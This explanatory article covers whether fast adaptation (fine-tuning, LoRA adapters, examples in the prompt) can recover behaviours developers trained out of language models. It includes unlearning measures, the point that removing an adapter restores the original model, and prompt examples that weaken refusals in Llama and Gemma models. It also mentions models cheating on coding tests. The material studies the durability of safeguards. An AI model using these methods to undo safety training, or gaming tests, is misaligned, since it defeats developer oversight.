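# Whether fast adaptation lets AI models recover behaviours that developers trained out

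## What training a behaviour out means, and how recovery is measured

Developers often train language models to stop doing something, such as cheating on programming tasks or giving out dangerous knowledge. Recovery is the return of such a behaviour after the model is given new examples or trained further. It can be quick, because current models pick up new behaviour from very little data. When it is, the earlier training may not have removed anything from the model, and may only have kept the behaviour from showing. Investigating this requires a measure of how many examples or how much further training recovery takes.

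### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training software compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this over a very large collection of text. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape how the model behaves.

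Developers choose a model's training data and procedure, and the training process then sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, that we specify how models learn but not what they learn. No line of code holds a given behaviour, so a developer who wants to remove one has to train the model again and check how it behaves.

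Developers use several post-training methods to train a behaviour out. In supervised fine-tuning, they write or collect examples of the answers they want and train the model to predict them. To stop a behaviour, they supply answers that do something else, such as refuse. In reinforcement learning, a program, a person or a second model scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model, and needs no separate scoring model.

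Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a model. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's prediction error on the unwanted text. Deeb and Roger describe another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). RMU disturbs the intermediate values the network computes on harmful text and preserves them on harmless text. Both methods only approximate exact unlearning, which would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues note in *CovarNav* (2023) that exact unlearning is possible only for simpler, well-structured models.

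### Capabilities, tendencies and knowledge

What a developer wants gone may be a capability, a tendency or a piece of knowledge, and each calls for a different test.

A capability is something the model can do, such as translate text or find a flaw in a program. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask for the work of a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might still work.

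A model's tendencies are the things it does by default, which are only some of the things it can do. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.91 for holding back unrequested advice across 30 scenarios in which a user wanted support, while comparable models scored between 8.0 and 8.9. With one added instruction not to advise unless asked, GPT-5 scored 9.32, so it was already capable of more restraint than it showed by default. Outsiders cannot determine why its default score was so low without access to its training. Cheating on tasks is also mostly a tendency. A model that can write a program to pass a test can usually also write one that games the test, and no developer wants to destroy the programming skill that both require.

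Knowledge means particular facts, such as the year of an event or a step in a chemical procedure. It is the easiest of the three to test cleanly, because a model often cannot work out one fact from others.

### Suppressed, partly removed or taught again

Suppose a behaviour has disappeared from a model's answers and 20 examples bring it back. The ability may have been intact, and the examples changed only when the model used it. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. The earlier training may instead have destroyed part of what the behaviour depended on, and the examples rebuilt that part. Or nothing may have been left, and the examples taught the behaviour as they would have taught it to any model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that work on undoing safety training often leaves open whether fine-tuning elicits a hidden capability or reintroduces it.

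Suppression is training that makes a behaviour rare without showing that the ability behind it is gone. Removal needs a stricter standard. A practical one counts a behaviour as removed if regaining it takes as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Deeb and Roger instead define removal by the information left in the weights. For example, if a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, its weights should not depend in any predictable way on which year it had learned. They express this as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. The two standards can give different results because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult. A model protected in this way could take a lot of training to regain the information even though it is still in the weights.

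Partial removal has been observed in small models. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on strings from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules. The share of dropped rules in the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. Internally, the models kept treating a dropped rule and its permitted synonyms as equivalent, and this faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Two models with the same clean output can therefore retain very different amounts of what they first learned, depending on how long the fine-tuning ran.

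### Why a count of examples needs a control

Whether twenty examples is few depends on the behaviour. Any model might learn a new punctuation habit from a handful of examples, but it would need a great many to learn a new language. Deeb and Roger call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring how fast a model relearns, since researchers cannot tell from the number of training steps alone whether the information was hidden or gone.

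The baseline is a control: a comparable model that never had the behaviour, given the same examples under the same conditions until it reaches the same level. The comparison then gives a savings score, a measure borrowed from research on human memory:

savings = 1 − (examples the suppressed model needs ÷ examples the control needs)

Suppose the suppressed model needs 20 examples and the control needs 500. Savings are then 1 − 20/500, or 96%, which points to suppression. If both models need 20, savings are 1 − 20/20, or zero, and the speed of the return is no evidence that anything survived. If the suppressed model needs more examples than the control, savings are negative. Scores in between are harder to interpret. Savings of 50% mean that the suppressed model needed half as many examples as the control, but they don't necessarily mean that half of the ability was still there.

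Zero savings also don't guarantee safety. In the second invented case, the behaviour still comes back after 20 examples because it is easy to teach. Anyone judging a safeguard needs the raw counts as well as the ratio.

The main difficulty is finding a comparable control. An untrained network with random weights has never had the behaviour, but it is a poor choice, as Marosi and Antal (2026) show in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models to predict chess moves but excluded replies to check from the training signal, though those moves stayed in the text the models read. Once the signal included these moves again, the models reached the required level with at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needed. The range rises to 3.1–7.5% when the preparatory steps that restarted training are counted. Compared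 with the untrained network, these models would therefore show savings above 92%, even though they had never been trained directly in the skill.

General learning speed does not explain all of this. The same chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled version of the rule, even though an untrained network could learn it as easily as the real one, so they had evidently learned part of the real skill from the rest of the game. In a stricter version, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models still ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Saying that a control model "never had" a behaviour can therefore only mean that it was never directly trained on it.

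Results are less one-sided with better-matched controls. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had once had the skill with never-trained models, matched for general progress and for the total probability they gave legal moves at the start. The never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens, which corresponds to savings of 80–95%. For subject–verb agreement in models trained on ordinary web text, the ratio was 0.8 to 2.7, or savings between −25% and 63%. Neither method of removing the agreement skill had reduced it to the never-trained level before relearning began. High savings therefore depend on the skill and how it was suppressed, and there is no reason to expect one figure for all models.

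### Relearning time

Unlearning researchers had been using the same idea for some years, calling it relearning time. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines it as the number of epochs (full passes through the data) that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on the forgotten data. Abbasi and colleagues explain that accuracy alone was not enough because a low score on forgotten data may come from merely adjusting the classifier's weights. Some studies timed relearning in seconds, which gives little insight into how the learning proceeds, according to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026).

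*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) added the control, a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. Its anamnesis index divides the number of training steps the unlearned model needs to come within a margin of the original accuracy, usually 5–10%, by the number the control needs. The margin is there because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to regain the rest. If steps stand in for examples, savings are 1 minus the index. An index near 1 is ideal. Values far below 1 mean that information remains, and values far above 1 suggest that the weights changed so drastically that the unlearning itself becomes detectable. In one test on small images, two unlearning methods scored 0.81 and 0.11, or savings of 19% and 89%.

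Like any savings score, the index can make modest differences look enormous when the control reaches the target very quickly, because it divides by the control's time. Chundawat and colleagues obtained values of 211 and 212 on two other networks, which they attributed to a control that had reached the target within a single epoch.

The larger obstacle is the compute needed to train a control model. Retraining an image classifier without one class takes little compute, but nobody repeats the pretraining of a large language model to obtain a control. Researchers instead work with small models, or fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to make it unlearn them. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on such facts overstate how well unlearning holds for knowledge from pretraining.

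### Testing on items that were held back

Relearning time has another flaw when the test uses the same items as the retraining. If a model produces a forgotten fact after being retrained on it, it may have learned the fact from the retraining. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the forgotten facts at random into two sets that give no information about each other. They retrain the unlearned model on one set and test it on the other. Any facts it recovers from the second set must have still been in the weights, because the retraining didn't supply them.

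For each dataset, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 held-back facts. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Because the original model still has the knowledge, the never-taught control is still needed to confirm that training on one set teaches nothing about the other. Guessing also keeps the rate above zero, since a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right.

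In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked this kind of test on models whose contents he knew in advance. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. To ensure that the facts were suppressed but not erased, he froze the lower layers, where they stayed encoded, and trained only the upper layers to stop giving the answers. For the control, he trained the original model again without those facts. The suppressed and never-taught models were almost impossible to tell apart by their answers, with scores of 0.52 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Retraining on half of the people and testing on the other half separated them better, at 0.65 to 0.80. The difference is real, but the separation is still far from perfect, and the result rests on one-word facts about 48 forgotten people per model.

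A held-back item's failure to return is weaker evidence than its return would be. In one experiment from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to suppress a memorised secret regained it within one to three steps of training on the secret itself. An unedited model took two steps, so we can conclude little from the step count. Fifty steps of training on related text that never contained the secret did not bring it back. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's intermediate values, still detected the secret perfectly, so better-chosen examples might have brought it back.

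Held-back items also work better for testing knowledge than tendencies. One stranger's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so a model that was never taught the held-back cities stays near chance. A tendency is expected to spread to new cases, so a model taught to flatter in 20 conversations will probably flatter in the twenty-first, whether or not it ever did so before. For tendencies, the held-back test alone therefore can't distinguish elicitation from teaching, and a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour is needed. Capabilities fall somewhere between. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never seen a check and taught it to answer checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The model improved on other knight checks but got slightly worse where blocking was the only legal reply.

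## How models learn from a few examples

In the mid-2010s, an image classifier needed hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures to learn a new category, because training changes a network's weights slowly, through many small adjustments. Researchers found that they could do the slow part in advance by training a network on many small tasks, after which it could learn a new task from a few examples. They called this meta-learning. Large language models later acquired much the same ability from ordinary pretraining, although nobody had designed that training to produce it.

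### Practice in episodes

Meta-learning divides training into episodes, small practice tasks that resemble the ones the network will face later. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues set out the procedure in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). To build an episode, the training program picks a few categories at random, such as cats and dogs. It draws a few labelled pictures of each, which form the support set, and more pictures of the same categories to test the network. The network takes the support set as part of its input and predicts the labels of the test pictures, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The next episode uses other categories, and the final test uses only categories that did not appear in training.

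The categories have to keep changing, because if the label "1" always meant cats, the network could memorise that and ignore the support set. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a study of one-shot learning in such networks, explains that episodes prevent a network from learning a consistent link between category and label. Developers want that link in ordinary classification, but here the network is meant to take the labels from the examples it has just received.

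A matching network converts each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the picture as a point in a space. It compares the embedding of a new picture x̂ with that of every support picture xᵢ and turns the similarities into shares a(x̂, xᵢ) that add up to 1. The prediction is a vote of the support labels yᵢ, each counted according to its share:

ŷ = Σ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

None of the network's weights change when a new category arrives. Vinyals and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Given one drawing each of 20 unfamiliar characters, their network correctly identified another drawing of one of them 93.8% of the time. Comparing the internal features of an ordinary classifier in the same way gave 69.5% accuracy.

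Vinyals and colleagues warn that the method stops working when new tasks differ too much from the practice tasks. They built a harder test by removing every dog from the training pictures and then asking models to tell kinds of dog apart. Given five categories with one example each, a model using a conventional classifier's features was 59.8% accurate on dogs and 87.6% accurate on new categories picked at random.

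### Classifying by averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel proposed a simpler method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). Their network also learns an embedding through episodes, but it averages the support examples of each category to get a single point, the prototype. It assigns a new picture x to category k with a probability that depends on d, the squared distance to each prototype c:

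p(k) = exp(−d(x, cₖ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−d(x, cⱼ))

Suppose the embedding has only two dimensions and each category has two support examples. Category A's examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 2), so its prototype is (1, 1). Category B's are at (2, 2) and (4, 2), so its prototype is (3, 2). The network places a new picture at (2, 1). Its squared distance from A's prototype is 1² + 0² = 1, and from B's it is 1² + 1² = 2. The probability of A is e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 73%, so the network labels the picture A. If the picture is part of training and A is the correct label, the error is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training adjusts the embedding to bring such pictures closer to their own prototype.

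A matching network using the same squared distances would choose B. It compares the picture with each example separately, and the distances are 2 and 2 for A's examples but 1 and 5 for B's. The closest example belongs to B, which raises B's share of the vote to 58%. With only one example per category, the average is that example, so the two methods are equivalent.

Snell and colleagues compared prototypical networks with matching networks on miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 categories. With five categories to choose from, prototypical networks scored 49.4% from one example of each and 68.2% from five. Matching networks scored 43.6% and 55.3%. Averaging cannot explain the gap with one example per category, because there is nothing to average. Snell and colleagues had also changed the distance measure and made the training episodes harder, with up to 30 categories in each instead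 of five. They suggest that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

### Training the starting weights

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) does change the weights for each new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine, who introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), wanted starting weights from which one or a few ordinary training steps would be enough. MAML has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the network begins at the starting weights θ and takes a step on the support examples of task i:

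θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the prediction error, ∇Lᵢ is its gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes) and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop measures the error of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on other examples from the same task, adds up the errors over several tasks, and moves the starting weights to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here β is the outer step size, and the gradient is with respect to θ. The starting weights don't need to perform well on any task until the inner step has updated them.

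A model with a single weight, θ, that predicts y = θx can illustrate one step. The correct weight is 2 in task A and 4 in task B. Let θ = 1, α = 0.25 and β = 0.05. Each task has one support example at x = 1 and one test example at x = 2.

- **Inner step, task A.** The model predicts 1 where the answer is 2. The gradient of the squared error is 2(1 − 2) = −2, so the adapted weight is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5.
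- **Inner step, task B.** The model predicts 1 where the answer is 4. The gradient is −6, and the adapted weight is 2.5.
- **Test.** At x = 2, the adapted models predict 3 and 5 where the answers are 4 and 8. The squared errors are 1 and 9, a total of 10.
- **Outer step.** The gradients of these errors with respect to the adapted weights are −4 and −12. Raising the starting weight by one unit raises each adapted weight by only half a unit, so the gradients with respect to the starting weight are −2 and −6. The new starting weight is 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.4.

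Starting from 1.4, the same inner steps lead to 1.7 and 2.7, and the total test error falls from 10 to 7.12. After many repetitions, the starting weight settles at 3, midway between the tasks. One example then takes the model halfway to either task.

In a real network, that factor of one half becomes a gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. When Finn and colleagues left it out, accuracy on miniImageNet with one example fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.1%, and the network computation ran about a third faster. Their experiment with sine waves shows what MAML adds to ordinary pretraining. Each task was a wave with its own height and shift. After MAML, a small network could reconstruct a wave from five points, even if all five lay in one half of the range. A network pretrained on all the waves together could not, because the same input has different outputs in different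 waves, and their average is not useful. Researchers have since used the outer loop to find weights that make adaptation harder.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse

Without changing any weights, prototypical networks did at least as well on miniImageNet as MAML, which scored 63.1% from five examples. MAML's weight changes may therefore contribute little. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues investigated whether MAML's inner steps greatly alter the network's internal features for each task, which would be rapid learning, or barely change them because they already suit new tasks, which would be feature reuse.

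"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained networks with MAML and then froze layers while the networks adapted to new tasks. The final layer had to stay adjustable because it connects features to labels, and the labels differ between tasks. The paper also tested a variant called ANIL (almost no inner loop), which adapts only the final layer during both training and testing. Another variant, NIL (no inner loop), discards the final layer at test time and compares new pictures directly with the examples, much as a matching network does.

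| What adapts to a new task | Accuracy, one example per category | Accuracy, five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Final layer only, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Final layer only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing all the lower layers reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one example, which could be noise. The 2.1-point loss with five examples is larger than the reported variation, so the lower layers probably did learn something in that case, though it was a small part of the total. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was above 0.9 in the lower layers and below 0.5 in the final one.

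The quality of the features depended heavily on the earlier training. Raghu and colleagues applied the NIL comparison to networks with different training histories. With one example, features from MAML training reached 48.4% accuracy, features from ordinary classification training reached 39.7%, and random features from an untrained network reached 32.9%.

All of these tests used new categories from the same collections as the practice tasks, which favours reusing features. *Meta-ticket* (2022), a later paper on few-shot learning, describes how BOIL, a method that adapts the lower layers and leaves the final one alone, outperformed both MAML and ANIL on less familiar tasks, where the test pictures came from a different dataset. Networks seem to reuse features that fit the new task and to benefit from changing those that don't. A behaviour that a model once had is about as familiar as a task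 can be, so if suppression leaves the features intact, a few examples could be enough for the model to use them again.

### In-context learning as a by-product of pretraining

GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight language model, learned from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, even though its developers had never trained it on episodes designed for this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case to complete.

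"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes learning from examples in a prompt as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and the processing of a single prompt as the inner loop. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a task within one passage, as in a list of words with their translations. A model that picks up the pattern from the first entries will predict the later ones better. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it also rewards learning from earlier text in the passage.

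On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples don't contain the answers to the test questions, so most of the gain must have come from better use of facts that GPT-3 already had, which is called elicitation. GPT-3 could also use information that wasn't in its pretraining. After seeing one definition of an invented word, it could use the word in a sentence. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it has met before. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues proposed that examples act as evidence that shifts a model between concepts it learned in pretraining.

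Larger models often benefited more from examples across the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, the smallest with 125 million weights. But size doesn't explain where the ability to use examples comes from. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for its origin in the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of Omniglot drawings so that they could vary one property of the data at a time.

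Each sequence consisted of eight labelled drawings of characters and a ninth for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also find the label in the context. Two tests then distinguished these strategies. The first used unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, which the network could learn only from the context. The second used familiar characters with no matching example in the context, so the network could label them only from what it had stored in its weights.

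In-context learning became stronger when Chan and colleagues increased the share of bursty sequences, raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, gave each character several possible labels, or used more varied drawings. Natural text has similar properties. A person's name may occur many times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, most words are rare, and many words have more than one meaning.

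These changes usually weakened memorisation, and no network in those experiments kept both abilities at a high level. Chan and colleagues achieved both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. They made each character's frequency proportional to 1 ÷ rankᵅ, where the most common character has rank 1. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. The network stored common characters in its weights and relied on the context for rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same curve.

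The design of the network also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of weights as transformers. In some runs, transformers lost part of their early in-context ability as training continued and relied on memorised labels instead. These were small networks trained on drawings, so the results apply to large language models only by analogy. They show that a network can reach the same answer through its weights or its context, so training that weakens one route may leave the other working.

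### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Few-shot fine-tuning stores what the examples teach in the weights. Adjusting all of GPT-3's weights took 1.2 terabytes of memory and produced another 350-gigabyte model for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues found a much cheaper way, which they describe in *LoRA* (2021). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W₀, LoRA uses

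W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. One of GPT-3's matrices has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 98,304 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

Training fewer numbers restricts how the weights can change. At rank 1, for example, every row of the change BA is a multiple of the same row. This restriction mattered little on the tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, and a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3. RoBERTa, an earlier language model, averaged 87.2 on eight language tests with 0.3 million trained numbers, compared with 86.4 after fine-tuning all 125 million of its weights.

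An adapter can also be undone by subtracting its update, BA, from the combined weights, which restores the original weights, W₀. Hu and colleagues present this as a quick way to switch a model between tasks. Suppressing a behaviour with an adapter therefore does not remove it from the underlying model, and anyone who has both the combined weights and the adapter can recover the original model.

LoRA reduces the number of weights to train, which is not the same as reducing the number of examples. The connection between the two comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, who studied how much of a model fine-tuning really needs to change in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). Their approach can be written as

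θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, z is a short list of numbers to train, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers across all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the shortest length of z that works about as well as full fine-tuning, with 90% of full performance as a common threshold. For one RoBERTa model, 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

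Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that larger models tend to have a lower one after the same number of pretraining updates. If a task requires setting only a few hundred numbers correctly, the examples have to supply much less information than if it requires setting millions. Aghajanyan and colleagues use this to derive limits on how badly a fine-tuned model can do on new cases, regardless of the model's total size. However, judging whether two sentences match is easy for a model that already represents their meaning, so an intrinsic dimension of 200 can't be assumed for a new language or a new field of knowledge.

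Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) searches for starting weights that need only a small change to learn a new task. Pretraining seems to produce such weights without this search. Because these weights also help a model learn behaviours it never had, a trained-out behaviour that returns quickly after fine-tuning may have been learned afresh rather than recovered. Distinguishing the two still requires a comparison with a control model that was never taught the behaviour.

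### Adapting during use

In the methods above, people prepare the examples and decide when to train, but other methods adapt the model as part of answering a question. In test-time training, software takes the examples in a prompt, often adds altered copies, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them before it answers. The software can then restore the original weights for the next question. The same few examples can therefore affect the answer through both the context and the weights.

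*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage or a task, the model produces a "self-edit" containing training data and, optionally, settings such as the learning rate. Software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write self-edits that improve its performance. Like MAML, SEAL has an inner loop that fine-tunes the model and an outer loop that trains it to adapt better.

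In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about passages that were no longer in its prompt. After reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on material it had generated itself raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model. More than half of the answers were still wrong, so the method did not reliably store what a passage said. In a second experiment, the model chose how to vary the few examples it received and which training settings to use on a simplified set of visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark.

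A follow-up from January 2026, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, used Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion weights. It defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to do better at a task, which could include gathering new data or rewriting the software around the model. In practice, both projects used a narrow version, in which the model supplies data and settings for a fixed training procedure.

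Another approach avoids fine-tuning at the time of use by having a separate network read a task description or a document and directly output the weights of an adapter. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025), one project on generating adapters, notes that a growing number of trained adapters are publicly available for many kinds of model. Such a network could bring a behaviour back without new examples because its own training had already used them. Counting only what the model receives at the time of use would then make recovery seem to require almost nothing, so a fair comparison with a control would have to include the data and compute used to train the generator.

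## Recovery through examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can sometimes bring a suppressed behaviour back. Developers would want to know how many examples this takes, and whether more post-training could make that number impractically large. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula that bears on both questions. It treats each example as evidence about which task the model is facing, and it separates two things that post-training could change: the probability of the suppressed task before any examples, and the model's knowledge of how to do the task.

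### The Bayesian law

Suppose a model could be doing either of two tasks: answering in the suppressed way or answering as its developers intended. Before the model sees any examples, the suppressed task has prior probability ρ. An example like those in the prompt has probability p under the suppressed task and q under the intended one. These two probabilities are the example's likelihoods.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a task given some examples is proportional to its prior multiplied by the likelihood of all the examples. If the examples are independent and equally informative, the likelihood of n of them is pⁿ under the suppressed task and qⁿ under the intended one. Dividing the first task's result by the second's gives the odds of the suppressed task:

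odds after n examples = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (p ÷ q)ⁿ

Each example therefore multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio, p ÷ q. The resulting probability of the suppressed task is its posterior, w. The model's output mixes the two tasks in these proportions, so the next example of the suppressed behaviour has the probability wp + (1 − w)q. Writing out w gives the law for two tasks:

probability of the next example = (ρpᴷⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qᴷⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (ρpᴷⁿ + (1 − ρ)qᴷⁿ)

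K scales the strength of each update. The derivation gives K = 1, but a real example consists of many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore fit K to the data. With K = 0.5, two examples make one full update.

Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and K = 1, so that each example triples the odds. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Eight examples multiply them by 3⁸ = 6,561, which is not quite enough to make the two tasks equally probable. A ninth raises the factor to 19,683 and makes the suppressed task more probable. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, this takes 17 examples.

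| Examples in the prompt | Posterior, prior of 1 in 10,000 | Posterior, prior of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.0002% |
| 9 | 66% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| 17 | 99.99% | 56% |
| 21 | over 99.99% | 99% |

Making the prior 10,000 times smaller delays the behaviour's return by only eight examples, because each example multiplies the odds. The behaviour also returns abruptly. With the larger prior, a safety test that stopped at five examples would show almost no sign of the behaviour, but after four more examples it would be the more likely task.

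Post-training that changed the likelihoods would have a greater effect. If it lowered p to 0.33, each example would multiply the odds by only 1.1, and overcoming a prior of 1 in 10,000 would take 97 examples. Even then, the output would hardly change, because the probability of the next example cannot rise above p. If p and q were equal, examples would not change the odds, so no number of them would bring the behaviour back. In these terms, training that only suppresses a behaviour lowers its prior, while removing the behaviour would mean making the likelihoods equal.

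The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it doesn't account for a model learning a new task from the prompt. It also fits unlearned facts less well than it fits tendencies, because an example of one fact is little evidence about another.

### Suppressing artificial sources

To test the law on models whose tasks they knew, Arora and colleagues trained small language models on artificial text from five sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Each document came from one source, and the five sources were equally common. The language models had 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million weights, and all were trained with about the same amount of computation.

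Each test prompt contained several short sequences from one source. Arora and colleagues recorded the probability the network gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. In networks with at least three layers, this probability rose as the prompt included more sequences. The priors they fitted to the curves were roughly equal across the five sources, which matches the training data, and K generally rose with the length of each sequence. The theoretical interpretation of the fitted values therefore seems correct, at least in this artificial setting.

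The Bayesian law fit the curves about as well as three rival formulas. Its error was 2.8% of the average probability, compared with 2.7% for each of a power law, a power law with bounds at both ends and a logistic curve. Given only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest more accurately, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the best rival, the power law. Once the first 10% was available, however, the power law was more accurate for the three largest networks.

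Arora and colleagues then suppressed four of the five sources by fine-tuning the networks on text from the remaining one. They used between 1% and 100% as much text as in five passes through the pretraining data. Small amounts changed the priors much more than the networks' knowledge of each source. Past a certain amount, the prior shifted suddenly to the favoured source, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. With enough fine-tuning, the fitted likelihoods for the suppressed sources also fell, so the training damaged what the networks knew about them.

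Giving every network the same number of training steps, rather than the same amount of computation, can exaggerate the effect of size. When Arora and colleagues did this, larger networks appeared to keep their knowledge of the suppressed sources much longer, but most of the difference arose because the small networks had never finished learning those sources.

Arora and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs in which the better text came from the favoured source and the worse text from one of the other four. DPO lowered the likelihoods for all five sources, including the favoured one. This is a known weakness of DPO, which can widen the gap between two texts while making both less probable. It also distorted the learning curves so much that none of the formulas fit them well. DPO changed more of the networks' task knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did,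 but some of this change damaged behaviour that the training was supposed to keep.

### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues next applied the law to seven post-trained models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights. The tests included two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires about undesirable traits, and a set of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. For these requests, they measured how likely the model was to begin a complying answer as they added examples to the prompt. This shows whether refusal weakens, but not how harmful a complete answer would be.

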